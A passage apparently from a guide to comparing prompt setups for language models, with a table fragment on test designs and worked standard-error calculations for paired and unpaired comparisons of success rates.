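| Odd wording or punctuation | Tuned model with examples | Majority vote over five layouts | Accuracy and spread |
| Great length | Tuned model with two examples | Base model with the same examples | Accuracy at the full length |

Restricting the output to valid labels doesn't help when the labels are swapped, because "positive" and "negative" are both valid. For long prompts, comparing a tuned model with a base model matters most at 3 billion parameters or fewer, where tuned models often did worse at finding specific items.

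A test with 200 prompts per option is enough to detect a large difference. Suppose one option succeeds on 140 prompts (70%) and the other on 160 (80%). If the two sets of prompts are different, the standard error of the 10-point gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{200}+\frac{0.8\times0.2}{200}}\approx 0.043,$$

so the 95% margin is about 8.4 points either way. Using the same 200 prompts for both options usually gives a more precise result. If only the second option succeeds on *b* = 30 prompts and only the first on *c* = 10, the standard error is

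$$\frac{1}{200}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{200}}\approx 0.031,$$

and the margin shrinks to about 6 points. A 5-point gap could still be chance in either case. With separate sets of prompts and success rates near 75%, it would take nearly 600 prompts per option to bring the margin down to 5 points. Anyone who tries many prompts or layouts should also retest the winner on new prompts, because the best of several scores is partly luck.
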